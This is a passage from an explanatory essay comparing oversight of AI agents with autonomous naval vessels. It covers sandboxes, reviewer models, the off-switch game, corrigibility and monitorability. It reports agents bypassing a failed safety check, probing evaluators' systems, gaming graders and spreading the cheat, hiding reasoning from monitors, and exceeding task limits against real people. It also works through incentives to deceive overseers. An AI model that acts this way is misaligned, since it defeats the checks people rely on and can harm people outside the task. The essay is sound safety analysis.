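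Users often undo this by granting permission permanently. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority did the same inside OpenAI. Anthropic's auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

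There is good evidence that people grant lasting permission to avoid interruptions, but no comparable measurement of how much harm expiry prevents. Expiry can also cause harm. If the agent's credential expires at 2 a.m., the database move stops partway through. A better credential would expire in two steps, so that the agent first loses the ability to start new batches and later the ability to finish or reverse the current one. The database itself should enforce both steps, because Khan found that a time limit in the agent's framework may pass without stopping an action already under way.

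### Limits outside the agent's software

A vessel is safer if a separate device can cut its engine regardless of the main computer's commands. The equivalent for an AI agent is a limit that the operating system, network or database enforces, so that nothing the model outputs can remove it.

This practice is already common. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs on a user's computer inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with network access off by default. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which the company allows expected network destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

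Limits like these greatly reduce the work of oversight. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The agents asked to go outside it for the other 720, and the reviewing model allowed 713. Of the seven refusals, four led the agent to a safer route and three reached a person. Without the reviewing model, all 720 requests would have interrupted people.

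Khan's results are the most direct evidence for putting the limit outside the agent. Khan built a small separate program, SoundGate, which holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, discards rejected actions and blocks repeats. It stopped every violation he had measured on all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. This works only if every action that can change something must pass through SoundGate. A database password left in a file would give the agent a way around it.

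A reviewing model also sits outside the main agent, but it judges actions rather than making them impossible. Anthropic's reviewer missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic says the reviewer usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of this kind, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it.

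Drawing the limits is harder for an agent than for a vessel. Instruments can measure most of what defines a vessel's operational envelope, but whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the action means. For example, the command that routinely sends code to a colleague's private store is almost identical to one that leaks the same code to a public store. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent should ask a person when its chance of success looks too low, when an action is irreversible or when the cost exceeds a budget. An outside program can enforce the budget and a list of irreversible commands, but the model itself usually estimates the chance of success.

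One drawback of tight limits is that people switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests bypassed. Willison instead wants to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a reviewer's mistake matters less. This is safer where the task permits it, but some tasks, such as moving a database, require that access.

### Commands blocked in the wrong state

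A boat under tow should reject a command to start its engine. Similarly, a database could block deletion of the old customer table until the new one has the same number of records and a backup less than a day old exists. The rule would apply to everyone, including an agent with a valid approval.

Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Before a command that could discard unsaved programming work, its software shows the reviewing model whether there is any. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These checks give the reviewing model better information, but they don't make the action impossible, as a true interlock would.

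Telling the reviewer more about the state of the system seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more of this information. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo wrote these attacks to defeat the reviewer, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary work.

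Agents can also find an interlock's bypass if it has one. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check, much like taping down a safety button. A person may need that option in an emergency, but the agent's credential should not allow it.

Listing the states is the larger difficulty, because a company's computer systems have far more of them than a small boat does, and other people keep changing those systems. A check can also go out of date after it passes but before the command runs. A database can avoid this by checking and deleting in one indivisible operation, but a reviewer outside the database usually can't. Interlocks therefore suit a short list of recognisable commands with severe effects better than they suit an agent's work as a whole.

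### A named person responsible

A ship has a master even when the master is ashore. The equivalent for an AI agent is a named person who approved its task, can stop it, and is accountable for the result. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, warns that responsibility can become diffuse when many people and companies contribute to an agent. It asks organisations to assign responsibility clearly and to audit whether their human oversight still works.

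Naming a person is a recommendation, and there is little evidence on whether it makes agents safer. There is better evidence on what happens when someone gives one agent in a team responsibility for safety.

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams achieved business goals better but behaved less in line with their developers' ethical aims. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the teams were less aligned and tried to fix the problem.

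In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even if the software treated no healthy patients. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

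In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

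Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part. Compared with a single agent, the teams less often tested the complete program on real data, less often discovered that it missed sick patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did. The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Averaged across the models, these were the gains over an unmodified team:

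| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Part of the gain that testing, discovery and fixing explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| One agent named safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The written specification barely changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious.

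The combination also worked best when agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. It brought most models within a few points of a single agent, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly in that task. On consulting proposals, a team of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

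All the models were Anthropic's, and an Anthropic model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts. The goals conflicted by design, so a higher safety score also meant higher costs. The study therefore shows how to make a team choose as a single agent would, not how to make a better choice. Srinivasan and colleagues compare their teams with bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, but they do not mention ships.

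The comparison with a ship's master is therefore an inference, and an incomplete one. A safety lead that is itself an agent cannot lose its job or go to court, so the study supports assigning the task to one member of the team but provides no evidence about human accountability. It does suggest that the role needs power as well as a title. A manager listed as an agent's owner who cannot stop it or see its work would have much less power than the safety lead had.

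### More freedom in stages

Navies operate autonomous vessels with a safety crew aboard before operating them empty, and run trials before deployment. The Singapore Consensus recommends the same sequence for agents, with autonomy "earned rather than granted by default". It also cites an Amazon Web Services scheme that automatically reduces an agent's freedom when it detects a security problem. IMDA advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them.

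Anthropic's release of auto mode is a reasonably good example of a staged release. The company used it internally and offered it as an option before commissioning outside tests. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and small-team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. The evidence published for the August change was more detailed than anything the US Navy has released about its USVs, though it came from the company that sells the product.

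A record without failures still leaves some doubt, as it did with the Navy's prototypes. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested the newest Claude models in auto mode on 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, ten times each, and no attempt succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not very independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Real attackers would also think of new scenarios.

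Individual users widen an agent's freedom much less systematically than navies do. They approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, but a programmer who has seen 200 harmless sessions has learned little about a mistake that happens once in 1,000 sessions.

This practice is hard to carry over mainly because an agent's record goes out of date quickly. A navy can run the same hull and software for years, but a company may change an agent's model several times a year, and each new tool or task changes what the agent can do. A good record on one task may not even predict performance on another. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender. Evidence should therefore count only for the combination of model, tools and task that produced it, and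 a new model should start again at an earlier stage, perhaps with a shorter trial. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live business, such as the customer database.

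## Why is an AI agent harder to oversee than a vessel?

The software that steers a USV sets a rudder angle and a throttle level, and its designers can limit both. An AI agent produces text, which the program around it can turn into almost any command, message or new piece of software. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, adds that agents can browse the internet and work with other agents. Even an agent limited to 100 different commands can combine them into ten billion sequences of five, and a sequence can do harm even when each command in it looks routine.

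An agent has so many options that it may take a route nobody planned for. In one test, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

A fast AI agent does many different things that someone would have to understand, whereas a ship's Phalanx gun, which also acts faster than any sailor can react, does only one. Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and a reviewer needs ten seconds to judge each action. The agent takes 1,800 actions an hour and the reviewer can check 360, so checking everything would take five reviewers. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own agents, 7.2% of actions needed to go outside the sandbox. At that rate, checking only those actions would take one reviewer about 22 minutes of each hour but leave the rest unchecked.

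Groups of agents can also act too fast for their overseers to keep up. tbreak, a technology site, describes an experiment in which one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader and shared it through a common library. The trick helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes, or one every 48 seconds. About 24% of the agents objected, but they had no way to stop it.

A vessel can damage only what its hull or weapons can reach. An agent with passwords for a company's email, payments and customer records can affect all three within a minute. A company can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same faults. Boats that run the same software share its faults too, but someone has to build, fuel and launch each boat, while running another thousand agents takes only computing power.

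The least familiar difference is that an agent may take its overseers into account. A boat's software obeys any stop command it receives without weighing it against the mission, and does not count being switched off as a loss. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple system shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when a system is general enough to consider disabling the button or persuading people not to press it.

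### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a small mathematical model. A machine is considering an action but is unsure whether the action would benefit the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's only goal is to benefit the person, and switching off counts as zero benefit.

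Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits and the person judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The machine does better by leaving the switch alone, although nobody has programmed it to obey, because the person's decision provides information the machine lacked.

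People make mistakes, though. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4.

That threshold falls as the machine becomes more confident. With equal stakes on both sides, waiting pays only if the person is wrong less often than the machine expects its own action to be wrong:

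| Person's error rate | Value of waiting if the machine is 60% sure (acting is worth 2) | Value of waiting if it is 95% sure (acting is worth 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 4 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 4.5 |

An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an underconfident one is ineffective, so a designer cannot solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. They also found that preserving the machine's incentive to wait reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for open-ended agents.

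The original paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that paper's assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the model to any pattern of error. The pattern matters for approval requests. If a person allowed every good action and stopped only 13.6% of the bad ones (the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers), waiting for approval would be worth about 2.5, only slightly more than the 2 from acting at once. Even a small loss from delay would cancel the difference.

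### When nobody answers

If the machine cannot reach anyone, it must choose between acting, worth 2, and stopping, worth 0. A system that maximises expected value acts, despite a 40% chance that the action is harmful. If a careful person will be back in the morning, waiting is worth 6 minus the value lost through delay, so the system waits only if it estimates that loss at less than 4.

A designer might add a penalty for acting without approval. If acting is worth 2, a penalty of 5 reduces that to −3, and the system stops. But if the stakes are ten times as high, acting is worth 20 − 5 = 15, so the penalty fails to stop the system when a mistake would do the most damage.

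A required fallback must therefore be a constraint, not one more option in the calculation. Without approval, the system doesn't take the action, however high it calculates the action's value to be. That calculation rests on the system's own estimates, such as the 0.6 above, and an overseer is needed largely because those estimates can be wrong. The system can still use its judgement within the constraint, for example to decide whether to pause a database move or undo it.

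The constraint loses 2 points on average each time in this example, and 60% of the actions it blocks would have been good ones. Navies accept the same kind of loss when a vessel that needs approval for each shot holds fire after losing its link. A machine also should not obey just anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

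Today's agents are language models that do not normally do calculations like these, so we cannot use the game to predict what a particular agent will do. The game does show that a helpful goal is not enough to keep a machine under human control, because the machine in the game aims only to benefit the person and still carries on when nobody answers.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. It should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any systems it creates can be corrected too.

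They doubted that uncertainty about goals would produce this. A system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It might still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, where the person's decision is the only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

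Rewarding a system for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing its task and 3 for shutting down after someone presses a button, and the chance of a press is 50%. On average it gets 6.5 points. If it can give up 1 point to deceive its programmers so that they never press the button, it gets 9, so it scores higher by deceiving them. If the reward for shutting down were 20 instead, the system would average 15 points by default but get 19 by giving up a point to provoke a press.

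Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction so that a system always assigns the same value to its shutdown button being pressed or not. Such a system shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. But the method fails in two other ways.

- The system has no reason to preserve its own ability to stop. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not accept even a tiny cost to make the machines obey the button too.
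- It may arrange its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction makes a press worth as much as the unpressed case, which is now 10, so the system prefers to build the device.

The first failure is more relevant to current agents, which often start other agents. Khan found pauses that halted only one branch of an agent's work. This is a practical version of the same failure, though ordinary software design caused it, not a system's incentives.

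Even defining "shut down" is difficult once a system is partway through a task. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system constructing a building should drop control of its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the building apart. A vessel's designers face a smaller version of this question when they decide whether the vessel should stop or return to base.

One objection to this work is that it analyses idealised systems that maximise a known mathematical function, and a language model may not behave like one. Soares and colleagues expected the eventual solution to look nothing like their framework. Others have proposed building systems whose final goal is to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such a system would switch itself off if it escaped control, instead of harming people. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down,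 as Soares and colleagues had warned, but the paper considers this less serious than they did.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has reasons to resist its creators and then block its ways of doing so, because a more capable system might find a way they missed. This is a reason not to rely solely on the constraint on unapproved actions. A company can still enforce a stop from outside the agent now, while researchers work on removing the incentive to resist.

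### Safe interruptibility

If a system learns from experience, stopping it may change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so trying to carry boxes earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the carrying more. In other settings, a robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

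The proposed remedy is to keep interruptions out of what the system learns. Pressing the button temporarily replaces the robot's behaviour, and the robot goes on learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some methods already work this way. Q-learning, a standard technique, updates its estimates using the best action available next, even if someone forced the robot to do something else. Another technique, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took, so forced stops distort its estimates. A small change corrects this by making Sarsa update as if the robot had chosen its next action freely.

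The result has several conditions. The method assumes that the task's reward is correct, so it does not help when the goal itself is wrong. During learning, pressing the button must sometimes have no effect, because a robot that is always stopped in a certain situation never explores what lies beyond it. The chance that a press works can approach certainty only gradually, which is hardly acceptable for an emergency stop on a boat. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the method extends to policy search, the family of methods that includes much of the reinforcement learning developers use on language models.

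"Safely Interruptible Agents" does not solve the problem of scheduled stops. Its example is an agent that is interrupted at 2 a.m. every night and should prepare by leaving its work in a good state. A navy makes similar preparations when it plans a period of radio silence. For an agent that can plan ahead, the advance notice creates the difficulty, because the agent has to prepare for the stop without trying to avoid it.

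### Are agents becoming harder to monitor?

Much of what overseers know about an agent comes from text that the agent writes. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that overseers can search this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the opportunity may be fragile.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's December report, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor the most capable AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

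*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and in simulations they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

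Models sometimes behave differently when someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor. A vessel's software can also perform differently at sea than in a trial, but only because the waves, traffic or radio conditions differ, not because it recognises the trial.

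These findings do not show how often models hide anything in ordinary use, because the researchers had explicitly told the models to leave material out. The models also struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable, though it bases this on two measures that it calls imperfect.

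On a USV, sensors record the rudder angle and engine speed. They can fail, but their readings don't depend on who will read them. The closest equivalent for an agent is a log kept by the operating system or network, rather than the agent's own account of its work. Such a log is harder to distort, but it may list a long series of ordinary commands without showing what they were for.

### How cheating spreads

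Agents that can see one another's work may copy bad behaviour, whereas a faulty boat does not pass its fault on to the boats around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

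| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, after learning that code which passes the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates in view | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in view | 94% |
| A cheat in view that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In a network of 256, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

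The most important result for an overseer is that agents cheated after seeing cheats that had been rejected. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Blocking a bad action may therefore not be enough if other agents can read about it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would help.

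Warnings from honest agents worked best early. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. In the large networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, so restarting an agent seems to remove most of the effect. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

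Most of the agents ran a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It is also uncertain how strongly such behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents in one incident probably found a message board full of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

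### Where software has the advantage

In some respects an agent is much easier to oversee than a ship. A company can pause an agent without worrying that it will drift onto rocks, copy it, record every command, and run it again from the same starting point. Vaid's experiments depended on this, showing agents the same cheat and changing only its label. Nobody can rerun the collision between two boats off California under the same conditions to see whether a different stop rule would have prevented it.

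Software trials are also quick. The US Navy's prototypes took two years to collect nearly 10,000 hours of autonomy data, while 1,000 copies of an agent could together run for 10,000 hours overnight. But a trial record without failures is good evidence of how a model will perform in real use only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Consistent behavior is less certain when a model's reasoning includes whether it is being evaluated.

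AISI's experience shows the value and limits of a pause. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work. A navy would struggle to recall and refit a fleet that quickly. But the pause could not undo the actions the agents had already taken against people outside the test.

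Many agents also have jobs as narrow as a vessel's. An agent that reads invoices and enters the amounts in a ledger needs only two or three commands, and a company can block all the others. It cannot interfere with its off switch, however capable its underlying model is, because none of its commands affect the switch. Naval practice suits such an agent well, and most of the problems that Soares and colleagues describe do not arise.

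The company has to keep the agent's range of actions narrow by limiting its access, because a narrow task description is not enough. The agents in AISI's incident had a defined task but also had access to the internet. If the company later gives its invoice agent a web browser to look up suppliers' addresses, the agent's possible actions become open-ended, even though its job has hardly changed.
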